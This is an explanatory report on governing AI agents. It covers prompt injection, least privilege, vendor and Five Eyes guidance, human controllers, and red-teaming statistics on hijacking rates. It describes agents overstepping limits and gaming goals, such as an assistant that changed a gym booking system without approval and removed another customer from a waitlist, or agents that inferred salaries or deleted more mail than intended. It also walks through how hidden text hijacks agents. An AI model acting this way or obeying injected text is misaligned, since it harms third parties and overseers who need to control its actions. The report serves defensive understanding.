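# Principles for controlling AI agents: human controllers, limited powers, observable actions, and the governance of identity, data and tools

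## What an AI agent is and why its authority needs limits

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses its own steps and uses software tools to complete a task. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can send an email, change a file or pay an invoice, using the same accounts and databases as an organisation's staff. Since 2023, companies that sell agents, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, have published principles for controlling them. The principles cover who may instruct an agent and who answers for it, which powers it has, how people can see what it did, and how an organisation manages the agent's identity, data and tools.

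The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that lets an agent place orders or handle customer records has arguably gone beyond that advice already, and it still has to decide how much authority to give the agent and under what controls.

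### The loop and the four components

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent in *Trustworthy agents in practice* as a model that directs its own processes and tool use, whereas ordinary software follows a fixed script. The model makes a plan and calls a tool, which is another program that can, for example, search a mailbox. It then reads the result and adjusts the plan, repeating this loop until it finishes the task or needs a person.

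Anthropic gives the example of an employee who asks Claude to file the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and vendor, chooses an expense category and submits the claim through the company's system. The system then flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude does not know the cap, so it asks whether it may fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. Once the employee agrees, it reads the policy and continues. Nobody programmed that step in advance. An agent's ability to choose its own steps makes it useful, but also makes its behaviour hard to predict.

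Whether a system counts as an agent is a matter of degree. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, sets no cutoff and rates systems by the complexity of the goals they can reach, the complexity of the setting, how well they adapt to surprises and how little supervision they need. Risk grows along the same scale. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) points out that each turn of the loop is another chance for the agent to reason badly, drift from what the user meant or take in an attacker's text, and that these errors can compound.

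Anthropic divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The model supplies the reasoning, but by itself it only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that turns the text into action. It manages the prompts, formats the tool calls, carries context from one turn to the next and keeps the loop running, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also holds standing instructions, such as never to submit an expense without the user's confirmation. Tools are the services the agent can call. Without a connection to the expense system, for example, the agent could read a receipt but not file it. The environment is the place where the agent runs and the files, websites and networks it can access from there, so the same agent has access to different data on a company laptop than on a personal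 phone.

Most security testing looks at the model, but Anthropic argues in its submission that the agent's other components matter more to the outcome once something has gone wrong. An attacker who tricks a model in a sealed-off environment with a few narrow tools can do far less than one who uses the same trick on the same model when it has access to a whole file system and a store of passwords.

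### An invented example: the purchasing agent

In this invented example, a machinery manufacturer has built a purchasing agent on a model it rents from an AI developer.

- **Tools:** a mailbox from which the agent can read and send email, a search function for the company's contracts, and the ordering system, in which it can place orders.
- **Data:** email from suppliers, contracts with their negotiated prices, and the record of past orders.
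- **Users:** four buyers in the purchasing department, who type requests to the agent. Suppliers write to the mailbox but have no right to instruct the agent.

When first installed, the agent has no spending limit and can open every contract on file. A typical request is "reorder the bearings from our usual supplier". The agent looks up the agreed price in the contract, reads the supplier's latest email for the delivery date, and places the order. This requires it to read text from someone outside the company and then, in the same loop, use the company's authority to spend money.

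### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that uses this combination. Someone hides instructions in content that an agent will read, and the model may follow them as if they came from the person it works for. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the system does so. David C disagrees with colleagues who assume that they have seen this problem before.

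Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares the way LLMs mix data and commands to the old telephone network. That network carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switches. The telephone company fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers now avoid it by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the text cannot run as a command, whatever it contains.

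A language model takes in one long sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The developer's instructions, the buyer's request and the supplier's email all go into that sequence, and nothing in the mechanism marks some tokens as commands and others as material to read. Developers can train a model to favour its user's instructions, label outside content as data, or scan it for attacks. These measures lower the odds of a successful attack, by an amount that depends on the model and the defences, but they don't build the missing distinction into the underlying technology. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that holds more privileges than the person making a request and ends up using them on that person's behalf. Engineers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but David C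 doubts that anyone will fully fix it in a language model.

David C words this as a forecast. Díaz and colleagues limit their claim to "current" model designs, which leaves room for a better one. Attacks on agents were also not yet widespread in March 2026, when Anthropic told NIST that its list of attacks came from its own research and testing rather than from observed incidents, and that most criminals still earned more from phishing and ransomware. Anthropic expected this to change as agents gained access to more valuable data.

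The useful part of David C's argument for anyone deploying an agent is its advice on estimating the damage an attacker could do. He advises assuming that an attacker who gets text in front of the model can call any tool the model can call, then asking what the worst result would be. At worst, an attacker could make the purchasing agent, as installed, place an order of any size with any supplier in the system or email the company's negotiated prices to a stranger.

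### Rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure

Those two outcomes match the two main risks that Díaz and colleagues name. A *rogue action* is anything an agent does that is unintended, harmful or against policy. *Sensitive data disclosure* occurs when an agent reveals private or confidential information to someone who should not have it. Prompt injection is a leading cause of both, but rogue actions can also happen without an attacker. In their example, a user who knows two Mikes asks an agent to "email Mike about the project update", and the agent sends confidential information to the wrong one. This rogue action is also a disclosure, so the two risks overlap. An agent can also misread the buttons on a complicated web page and buy something by accident.

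Anthropic's submission to NIST adds cases in which the agent stays within its permissions. One agent has no access to email but finds that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Another is barred from the personnel system but works out people's salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage, all of which it is allowed to read. A third is asked to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user meant only that person's emails from the last month, but the agent deletes both sets in full. The wording does favour the larger deletion, but a human assistant would probably have checked before deleting a month of mail.

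These cases are hypothetical, but ABC News in Australia reported a real one in August 2026. A user had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. According to a notice published the next day by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the assistant changed the booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The agency classed the behaviour as specification gaming, which means reaching the stated goal in a way that defeats its intention. The harm was small, but the other customer had never agreed to deal with an agent.

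Existing security rules do not clearly cover such events. The US federal definition of a cybersecurity incident is based on acts "without lawful authority" that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. An agent that uses the calendar access its user gave it arguably has lawful authority, and the agent that inferred salaries read nothing it was barred from reading. Anthropic asked NIST for new terms to describe these failures. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a digest of the replies to NIST, records the same complaint from Microsoft. Until the definitions change, a security team that watches for break-ins may not notice an agent with valid credentials pursuing the wrong goal.

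How much harm an agent can do depends on its permissions, whether or not an attacker is involved. Díaz and colleagues write that the impact of a rogue action scales directly with the agent's authorised capabilities, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies agree. An agent that can only draft an order for a buyer to read will still misunderstand requests, but the result will usually be a wasted draft.

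### Authentication, authorisation, auditing and least privilege

Computer security has standard terms for deciding who may do what. NIST defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. For a person, this can mean checking a password or staff badge. Authorisation, which comes next, is defined by NIST as granting access privileges to a user, program or process, and the word also covers the privileges themselves. Auditing is keeping and examining records of who did what, so that people can reconstruct events later. When the purchasing agent places an order, the ordering system authenticates the agent, checks that it is authorised to place orders, and records the order in the audit log.

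Least privilege is the rule for how much to authorise. NIST's *least privilege* entry describes it as restricting users, and the processes that act for them, to "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". A payroll program needs the payroll records and the bank connection, and its designers can write that list once. An agent is harder to fit to the rule. This week the purchasing agent needs the bearings contract, and next week it may need any of several hundred others. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from NIST, ask outright how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable when it goes into use. They invited public answers, and the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes the project as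 soliciting comments. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI", for super intelligence, is the term the page now uses for AI.)

Díaz and colleagues propose permissions that change with the task, so that an agent helping with creative writing cannot delete files. They also propose a policy engine, software outside the model that checks each action before it happens. Anthropic explains that tight limits can make an agent less useful. A company can give an agent built for a single workflow very narrow access, but an agent meant to handle whatever its user brings needs broad access and must rely more on other safeguards.

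Authentication and authorisation alone do not prevent an agent from being misused. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario much like that of the purchasing agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, on the day the agent goes live. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent relies on and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Every check succeeds because the agent is what it claims to be and has permission for each step. The audit log also looks normal, which delays discovery. Narrower permissions would have greatly reduced the damage the attacker could do, though they would not have kept the attacker out.

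### The developer, the deployer and the user

Several parties could set those limits. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the *model developer*, which trains the model; the *system deployer*, which builds and runs the system around it, including its instructions, tools and interface; and the *user*, who starts the agent and gives it a goal. A company may fill more than one role or share a role with others. If a software firm builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's model and infrastructure, OpenAI is the developer, OpenAI and the firm are both deployers, and the customer who wants a meeting arranged is the user.

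"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" illustrates divided responsibility with a user outside Japan who asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, and the deployer could have required approval before any purchase. The user could have declined to let an assistant known to make mistakes spend money, and even the airline could have required a human to approve the sale. Since each of them could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others, and the person who ends up paying may be someone who had no reasonable way to stop it.

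Shavit and colleagues want at least one human entity, meaning a person, a company or another legal body, to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. They do not say which one, and the answer may depend on the setting. They suggest that a doctor who uses a diagnostic agent in a hospital might bear more of the responsibility, whereas the maker of an app might bear more of it if the app is sold to the public as a personal diagnostic tool.

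The invented company is the deployer of its purchasing agent, and its buyers are the users. Suppose the agent orders ten thousand bearings when the buyer wanted one thousand. The company could have prevented the loss most easily, since it chose the agent's tools and didn't set a spending limit. A better model might also have caught the error, the buyer might have checked the order, or the supplier might have called to confirm it.

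## What the major vendors recommend and where they agree

The company that installed the purchasing agent can consult guidance from firms that sell agents when deciding what limits to set on the agent. OpenAI published practices in December 2023, and Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) have since published guidance. Much of the advice overlaps, but the vendors differ in how far they rely on the model itself to behave well. Government cyber security agencies are more cautious than the vendors about which tasks an agent should do at all.

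### The vendors' documents

OpenAI's 2023 white paper, by Shavit and colleagues, proposes seven practices:

1. Test whether the agent is suitable for the task.
2. Require approval for important actions, and rule some actions out entirely.
3. Give the model cautious defaults, such as assuming that users would rather not spend money.
4. Let users see what the agent did and how it reasoned.
5. Have a second AI system monitor the agent automatically.
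6. Make it possible to trace the agent to its user.
7. Make sure the user can always shut the agent down.

The paper presents these practices as a starting point for discussion. It lists open questions for each one, such as how to keep reviewers from approving actions without thinking, and states that it has no strong recommendations yet on how to structure accountability. It also warns that none of the practices cover the cybersecurity needed to keep attackers from hijacking an agent. A company that followed the paper in 2023 would have known to require approval for large purchases, but not how to handle a supplier's email containing hidden instructions.

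OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, an undated page for developers, treats prompt injection and the leaking of private data as the main risks. It advises developers to pass only fixed fields, such as a price or a date, from one step to the next, because a whole email leaves more room for hidden instructions. *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), OpenAI's guide for corporate security teams, explains that a valid credential can let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. It therefore tells teams to verify on whose behalf the agent is acting. OpenAI also sells Frontier, a platform on which each agent has its own identity and explicit permissions.

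Google published its three principles in May 2025, in a paper by Díaz and colleagues that introduced a longer, forthcoming one. Agents must have well-defined human controllers, their powers must be limited, and people must be able to observe their actions and planning. The first principle requires a system to reliably distinguish its controllers' instructions from everything else it reads. Current models cannot do this rigorously, which is one reason Google adds controls outside them. *AI agent security* (Chuvakin, 2025) restated the principles for Google Cloud's customers and added a fourth, defence in depth, which Díaz and colleagues had already made their overall strategy. It means layering safeguards so that one failure does not defeat them all.

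Anthropic followed in August 2025 with *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, which it called an early framework and expected to revise. Its five principles are to keep humans in control, make agents' behaviour transparent, align agents with human values and expectations, protect privacy, and secure agents' interactions with other systems. These are mainly commitments about Anthropic's own products, whereas Google addresses anyone who builds an agent. In April 2026 Anthropic described how it had applied the principles, with examples of human control, alignment and security.

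Microsoft's guidance is mostly in the documentation for two products. Entra Agent ID, which is generally available, extends the company's directory of user accounts to agents. Agent 365, which was in preview in May 2026, applies an organisation's policies to agents that work in Microsoft's office software. Every agent identity must have at least one sponsor. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* defines a sponsor as a business owner accountable for the agent's purpose, its lifecycle and reviews of its access. A technical owner, who manages the agent's configuration, is optional.

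AWS drew its four principles from its reply to a request for information that NIST issued in January 2026. In AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, Mark Ryland, Riggs Goodman and Todd MacDermid write that secure development practices apply to every component of an agent, and that traditional security controls still apply in full. They ask organisations to enforce limits through fixed controls outside the agent, and to give an agent more autonomy only as its performance justifies it. To judge performance, an organisation records what the agent recommended, what the human decided and what happened. If the record is good, people can move from approving an operation in advance to reviewing it afterwards, and eventually leave it to the agent.

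### Seven requirements compared

The table covers the documents and product pages described above. "Implied" means the vendor describes something close to the requirement without stating it, and "absent" means the documents do not mention it, although the vendor's products may provide it.

| Requirement | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable human | Stated: a person or legal body answers for each direct harm | Stated: every agent has defined controllers | Implied: humans keep control, but nobody has to be named | Stated: at least one sponsor | Implied: records link actions to the user who invoked the agent |
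| Approval | Stated | Stated: for critical or irreversible actions | Stated: before high-stakes decisions | Implied: some templates include human review | Stated: for high-consequence actions |
| Limited powers | Stated | Stated: limits change with the task | Stated: Claude Code can only read by default | Stated: agents see only what people share with them | Stated: fixed controls outside the agent |
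| Identity | Stated: optional in 2023, standard in Frontier | Stated | Absent | Stated: the basis of the whole approach | Stated |
| Data protection | Stated in later guidance | Stated: separate memory for each user | Stated: a principle of its own | Stated: sensitivity labels and loss prevention | Stated: controls on the data an agent can reach |
| Logging | Stated: a ledger of actions | Stated | Implied: users see a live task list | Stated | Stated: agents cannot alter the logs |
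| Ability to stop | Stated | Implied: users can revoke authority | Stated | Stated: administrators can disable agents | Absent |

All five vendors say that agents need limited powers and that data needs some protection. They agree less about the ability to stop an agent. AWS doesn't mention it, even though it warns that an agent can carry out an unintended action before a human can intervene. AWS does say that organisations should be ready to bring back human oversight, but approving future actions is different from halting the current one.

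Some matching cells also hide differences. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all require a human to be responsible for the agent, but Google's controller gives the agent instructions, whereas Microsoft's sponsor might never use it. OpenAI's "human entity" can be a company. For the purchasing agent, Google's controller could be a buyer, Microsoft's sponsor could be the head of purchasing, and OpenAI's human entity could be the manufacturer itself.

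### What limited powers require

The vendors' agreement on limiting agents' powers may not mean much, because it is hard to imagine a vendor recommending unlimited powers. Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling (working out in advance what could go wrong with a system), raised this objection in Shostack + Friends' *Google’s approach to AI Agents*, an otherwise favourable review. He responded to Google's principle "Agent powers must have limitations" with "Really? Thank you so much!" He then partly answered his own objection by pointing out that nobody seemed to have stated such a rule for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting models to tools and data. Without strong authentication and authorisation in the standard, he wrote, developers would build their own, in many cases badly. Anthropic's framework, published soon afterwards, described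 MCP controls that let users block particular connections or grant one-time access.

Díaz and colleagues also give requirements that a deployer can check. An agent must not be able to raise its own permissions beyond what someone authorised in advance. Its users must be able to inspect and revoke the authority they have given it. As an example of a fixed rule, the paper describes a system that blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. The purchasing agent, as first installed, would fail Google's version of the principle.

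Google doesn't provide a method for choosing the figures. Díaz and colleagues tie an agent's limits to its purpose and its user's tolerance for risk, and they acknowledge that it is difficult to write rules for a large range of actions. In their example, an agent that sends an email after reading a document could be leaking data or sending a colleague a summary the user asked for, and a simple rule cannot distinguish the two cases.

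Shostack also wanted Google to state more clearly which security tasks belong to its customers, because he thought they would have to do most of the testing it recommends. He found the term "alignment" ambiguous as well. Google's paper defines it as matching the user's intent, but he asked whose interests the agent would follow if the travel company Expedia used Google's model to sell him a ticket. A deployer that limits an agent's powers according to the user's wishes has to answer the same question when the deployer's interests differ from the user's.

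### Fixed rules, training and directories

AWS is the firmest of the major vendors about putting controls outside the model. It tells organisations to enforce security through fixed controls in the infrastructure rather than through the agent's reasoning, internal guardrails or prompts. AWS calls these controls a "security box", and every exchange between the agent and the outside world passes through it. A rule in separate software still applies even if an attacker's text overrides an instruction in the prompt.

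AWS adds that manipulating the model cannot bypass these controls. This is true of actions the rules forbid, provided the rules are complete and the software works. For everything else, AWS tells customers to assume an agent can do anything its permissions allow.

Google also sets its hard limits outside the model but gives AI a larger part in the defence. Its second layer includes training models on examples of attacks and using smaller models to scan inputs and outputs for signs of an attack. Díaz and colleagues consider neither layer sufficient alone, because fixed rules miss context and models can still be fooled. AWS offers classifiers in addition to its fixed controls, and thinks specialised agents might one day replace some of those controls.

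Anthropic puts more weight on training the model to ask. Its products also have settings outside the model that let users allow an action, block it or require approval, but many problems arise mid-task that no setting covers. Anthropic therefore places Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing rather than assuming. Claude's constitution, a document that shapes this training, also favours seeking clarification. Anthropic reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. The company's own figures suggest that Claude responds to difficulty, but they do not establish that it stops at the right moments.

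Rules and training catch different mistakes. If an agent prepares an order for ten thousand bearings instead of one thousand, a spending limit stops it only if the total exceeds the limit, but a model trained to ask for confirmation might flag the unusual quantity. If hidden text in a supplier's email has taken over the agent, the model may not flag anything, and the spending limit is the better protection. A deployer would want both, and should set the limit on the assumption that the training has failed.

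The vendors also differ on prompts. OpenAI's developer page says the best remedy for errors caused by misunderstanding is a better prompt, with clear policies and examples. AWS's objection to prompts concerns attackers, so a deployer can follow both pieces of advice as long as it does not rely on the prompt for security.

The advice on approval is harder to reconcile. OpenAI tells developers who use MCP tools to let users confirm every operation, including those that only read data, so a buyer would have to approve each contract search as well as each order. AWS wants people to approve only high-consequence actions. It warns that too many requests make approval reflexive and shift liability to "humans who have been placed in a position to fail". Anthropic lets Claude Code, its programming agent, read the files in its working directory without asking, and says that users sometimes stop paying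 attention to repeated prompts. Shavit and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that approvals could become a "rubber stamp", so OpenAI seems to be accepting a risk that its own researchers identified.

Microsoft starts with the directory, where an administrator who finds an unfamiliar agent can look up its sponsor to learn whose it is. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) calls sponsors "a critical attribution mechanism" and says that the system must be able to look them up quickly and reliably. Microsoft then applies many of the same policies to agents as to staff, but it acknowledges that Agent 365 "doesn't control internal behavior". An organisation's IT department can disable another company's agent that does not support the required controls.

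A well-kept directory can also leave a serious gap in data protection. Microsoft warns that an agent with its own identity may have access to content that some people in a conversation are not authorised to see. Unless the organisation adds guardrails, the agent might use that content to answer anyone who can talk to it. A junior buyer could learn from the purchasing agent what is in a contract the buyer has no permission to open, even though the agent has a valid identity, a sponsor and correct permissions.

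### The Five Eyes guidance

Six government agencies take a more restrictive view of where organisations should use agents at all. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, all from the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, published their joint guidance on 1 May 2026. It sorts the risks of agents into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when someone steals its credentials or impersonates it.
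- Design and configuration risks come from an insecure set-up. In the agencies' example, a customer support agent checks permissions only at start-up, so it continues to trust an outside component after an attacker has taken that component over.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that act in unexpected ways. An agent with the goal of keeping a system running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
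- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. If one agent invents a fact, others may accept it and act on it.
- Accountability risks arise when people cannot establish what caused an action, for example when several agents share the work of approving a payment and each keeps only part of the record.

Google's Chuvakin suggests that if a job becomes too complex for a human to oversee, an organisation should divide it among several agents with smaller tasks. Each agent may then be easier to supervise, but the agencies' examples in the last two categories show how errors can spread between agents and become harder to trace. An organisation that divides work this way would also need a record covering the whole chain of agents.

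The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend much the same controls as the vendors, including a separate identity for each agent, minimal permissions, logs, and human approval for high-impact actions. They specify that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary. Anthropic, by contrast, relies on the model to judge when to ask. The two approaches are compatible if the deployer sets a minimum list of actions that require approval and treats the model's own questions as an addition.

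The main disagreement is over the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Microsoft also recommends starting with low-risk interactions, but as a way for users to get comfortable "before trusting it with more sensitive tasks". AWS's earned autonomy is similar, although AWS expects some limits to be permanent. The agencies also recommend phased deployment, so their limit could be temporary. They write that until security practices, evaluations and standards mature, organisations should put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency gains.

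The agencies' guidance is not entirely consistent about its low-risk limit. It first notes that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence, and later recommends controls for high-stakes actions, such as approval by several agents and then a human. Perhaps the agencies expected many readers to go beyond the limit. The guidance does not define "low-risk", so those readers have no clear test for when they have gone too far.

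They also suggest that an organisation consider alternatives to an agent, including cutting a repetitive process that has little value. Among the vendors, OpenAI came closest to this in its 2023 paper, which proposed testing whether an agent suits the task. The manufacturer might find, for example, that an ordinary program could reorder standard bearings at a fixed price, and that only unusual purchases need an agent.

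### How much the agreement proves

The five competing companies and six government agencies all started from the same body of older security doctrine, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the controls are right than if they had each arrived at them independently by watching agents fail. Chuvakin recommends authentication, authorisation and auditability under the heading "Go old school with traditional security". AWS says that agents do not require a new security paradigm, and the agencies list security prerequisites, such as least privilege and short-lived credentials, that apply to any software. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) also found widespread agreement in the replies to NIST that established cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting.

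The common origin of the advice does not make it wrong, and the long record of least privilege in ordinary computing is evidence for that principle. But that record comes from programs whose needs engineers could list in advance and from employees who can stop when something seems odd. AWS notes that agents may not recognise ambiguities that are obvious to people. The old rules probably still reduce the damage an agent can do, but it is less certain how well they protect against bad decisions an agent makes within its permissions.

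The companies have also discussed their advice with one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, replied to NIST on behalf of its members in March 2026. Its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) cites documents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three months later, the Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) set out shared practices, drawing on discussions among security experts inside and outside the Forum. Such collaboration can spread good ideas and catch mistakes, but the resulting documents cannot count as independent confirmation of the advice.

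The vendors also have a commercial interest in adoption. After setting out its principles, AWS describes the AWS products that implement them, and it opens another security framework by offering a free assessment. Microsoft says that it wants to avoid "over-governing agent behavior". AWS also argues that the benefits of agents clearly outweigh the risks in many domains, and that rapid adoption by business and government confirms this. Shavit and colleagues had earlier argued that a company that believes its competitors are using agents may feel pressure to adopt them without proper checks, even if every company would have preferred to go slower. Adoption can therefore be rapid whether or not the benefits outweigh the risks.

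A vendor also loses customers if its agents cause expensive accidents, so it has reason to recommend controls that work. Its admissions of weakness deserve extra weight because they do not help sales. Anthropic says that its safeguards against prompt injection, even when combined, "are not a guarantee", and OpenAI warns that agents can still make mistakes or be tricked even when developers take every measure it recommends.

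The government agencies, which don't sell agents, recommend largely the same controls as the vendors, so commercial interest alone is unlikely to explain the vendors' advice on how to restrict an agent. The agencies and the vendors disagree about how much work to give agents, and a seller's interest would be most likely to affect its judgement on that question. A deployer can reasonably adopt the shared controls as a minimum while giving less weight to vendors' assurances that the controls make sensitive work safe.

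Comparing agents with and without these controls, on the same tasks and under the same attacks, would provide better evidence. Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that there was no rigorous, standardised way to compare how well agent systems resist prompt injection. Companies test their own products with their own methods, and nobody independently verifies the results.

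## Who counts as an agent's human controller

Google's first principle, that every agent must have well-defined human controllers, covers three roles: instructing the agent, providing the permissions it acts under, and answering for it when an instruction goes wrong. An employee whose assistant manages only their own mailbox fills all three. When four buyers share one agent, different people may fill these roles. The buyer who makes a request may not be allowed to open the contract that the agent reads, and the person who has to explain the agent to an auditor may never have used it.

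### Controlling users, sponsors and owners

Díaz and colleagues give all three jobs to the "controlling user", who issues the instructions. The agent typically acts as this user's proxy and inherits their access. Díaz and colleagues require a controller partly for accountability, but they do not provide for anyone else to answer for the agent.

Microsoft makes a sponsor accountable for the agent and has an optional owner manage the technical side. The sponsor also requests access for the agent and gives the business reason. In a security incident, the sponsor may have to judge whether the agent's behaviour was expected. The owner can be a software account, so having an owner does not guarantee that a person is in charge.

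| Job | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Instructs the agent | Controlling user | Any authorised user; no administrative title |
| Supplies the permissions | Controlling user, whose access the agent typically inherits | A user, or the agent's own account |
| Answers for the agent | Controlling user, by implication | Sponsor |
| Maintains its settings and credentials | No named role | Owner |

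In Microsoft's system, a sponsor is responsible for an agent but cannot change its settings. If the head of purchasing sponsors an agent and wants to lower its spending limit, she has to ask an owner or administrator to do it. She can disable the agent, but she can't turn it back on. Microsoft's documentation used to say that sponsors could do both. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a page that tracks changes to the documentation, shows the correction.

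Microsoft allows each agent identity to have up to 100 sponsors, who can include outside guests and certain kinds of groups. Every member of a sponsoring group gets a sponsor's rights. Groups provide cover when someone is on holiday or resigns, but an agent with 100 sponsors could meet the sponsorship requirement without any of them feeling responsible for it.

### Separating instructions from everything else

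Google's principle also requires a system to "reliably distinguish instructions originating from an authorized controlling user versus any other input". Ordinary engineering can do part of this, since the company's login system can identify which buyer typed a request and the mail server can record that a message came from outside. Díaz and colleagues call for secure input channels that preserve this distinction.

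The difficulty starts when the harness combines the request and the email into a single sequence of tokens for the model. Google suggests that developers ask whether an agent can clearly separate trusted from untrusted input at this step. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, argues in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (Willison, 2025) that this question "implies a solution that does not exist", and notes that Google concedes this soon afterwards in its paper. No current model can therefore meet the requirement by itself, so a deployer has to apply it to the whole system, including the software that checks the model's actions.

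Developers still try to teach the model the difference. The harness usually marks each piece of text with a role, such as developer, user or tool result, to show where it came from. But these markers are also just tokens, so the model can still follow instructions from a role that has no authority to give them.

Developers give the markers more weight by training models to rank instructions by source, so that the developer's rules come before the user's requests and text inside a tool result has no authority. A US government notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists this ranking, known as an instruction hierarchy, among the novel approaches to agent security. Like training on examples of attacks, it makes the model more likely to behave correctly, but a new attack may still overcome it. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which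 training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may consist of the same attack repeated.

Anthropic uses what it calls probes to scan tool results for anything that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on them. Some of its products also have a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack on those products has to get past both checks, though either can make mistakes.

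Willison doubts that defences without guarantees are worth adding, and prefers Google's policy engine. He contrasts Google's approach with a stricter rule from a paper on design patterns for agents. Under that rule, the system must make it impossible for any untrusted text the agent has read to trigger a consequential action. The purchasing agent could comply by fixing the supplier, quantity and price of an order before opening the supplier's email. That would work for a routine reorder of bearings, but not for a purchase that depends on the supplier's answer.

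### How often attacks succeed

Measured success rates partly answer Willison's doubt, although they depend heavily on the attacker. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in January 2025, describes tests of an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich with simulated email, banking and travel tools. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back from development. Repeating attacks also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25.

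That model is now old, and the newer results are much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

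Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to induce, which would be unusual for a real attacker. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, rather than an estimate of how often attacks happen. The published rates also include experiments that participants ran before submitting an attack for judging. Counting only the 67,634 submitted attempts, about 13% succeeded.

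The choice of model also matters. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round.

Anthropic used attacks from a later set of 28 scenarios to estimate an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. Its system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model in July 2026, gives the figure as 2.0% for Opus 5, 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8, 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and OpenAI's own tests ranked Sol and Luna in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's average success rates for attacks hidden in outside content as 3.77% for Sol and 2.94%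 for Luna.

OpenAI's results also show a difference between attacks from users and attacks from outside content. Sol failed on only about 0.05% of attacks sent directly through chat. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) relays a similar gap for a newer model, with 99.99% robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones. If the second figure is right, roughly one in 35 indirect attacks, the kind a supplier's email could carry, still succeeded.

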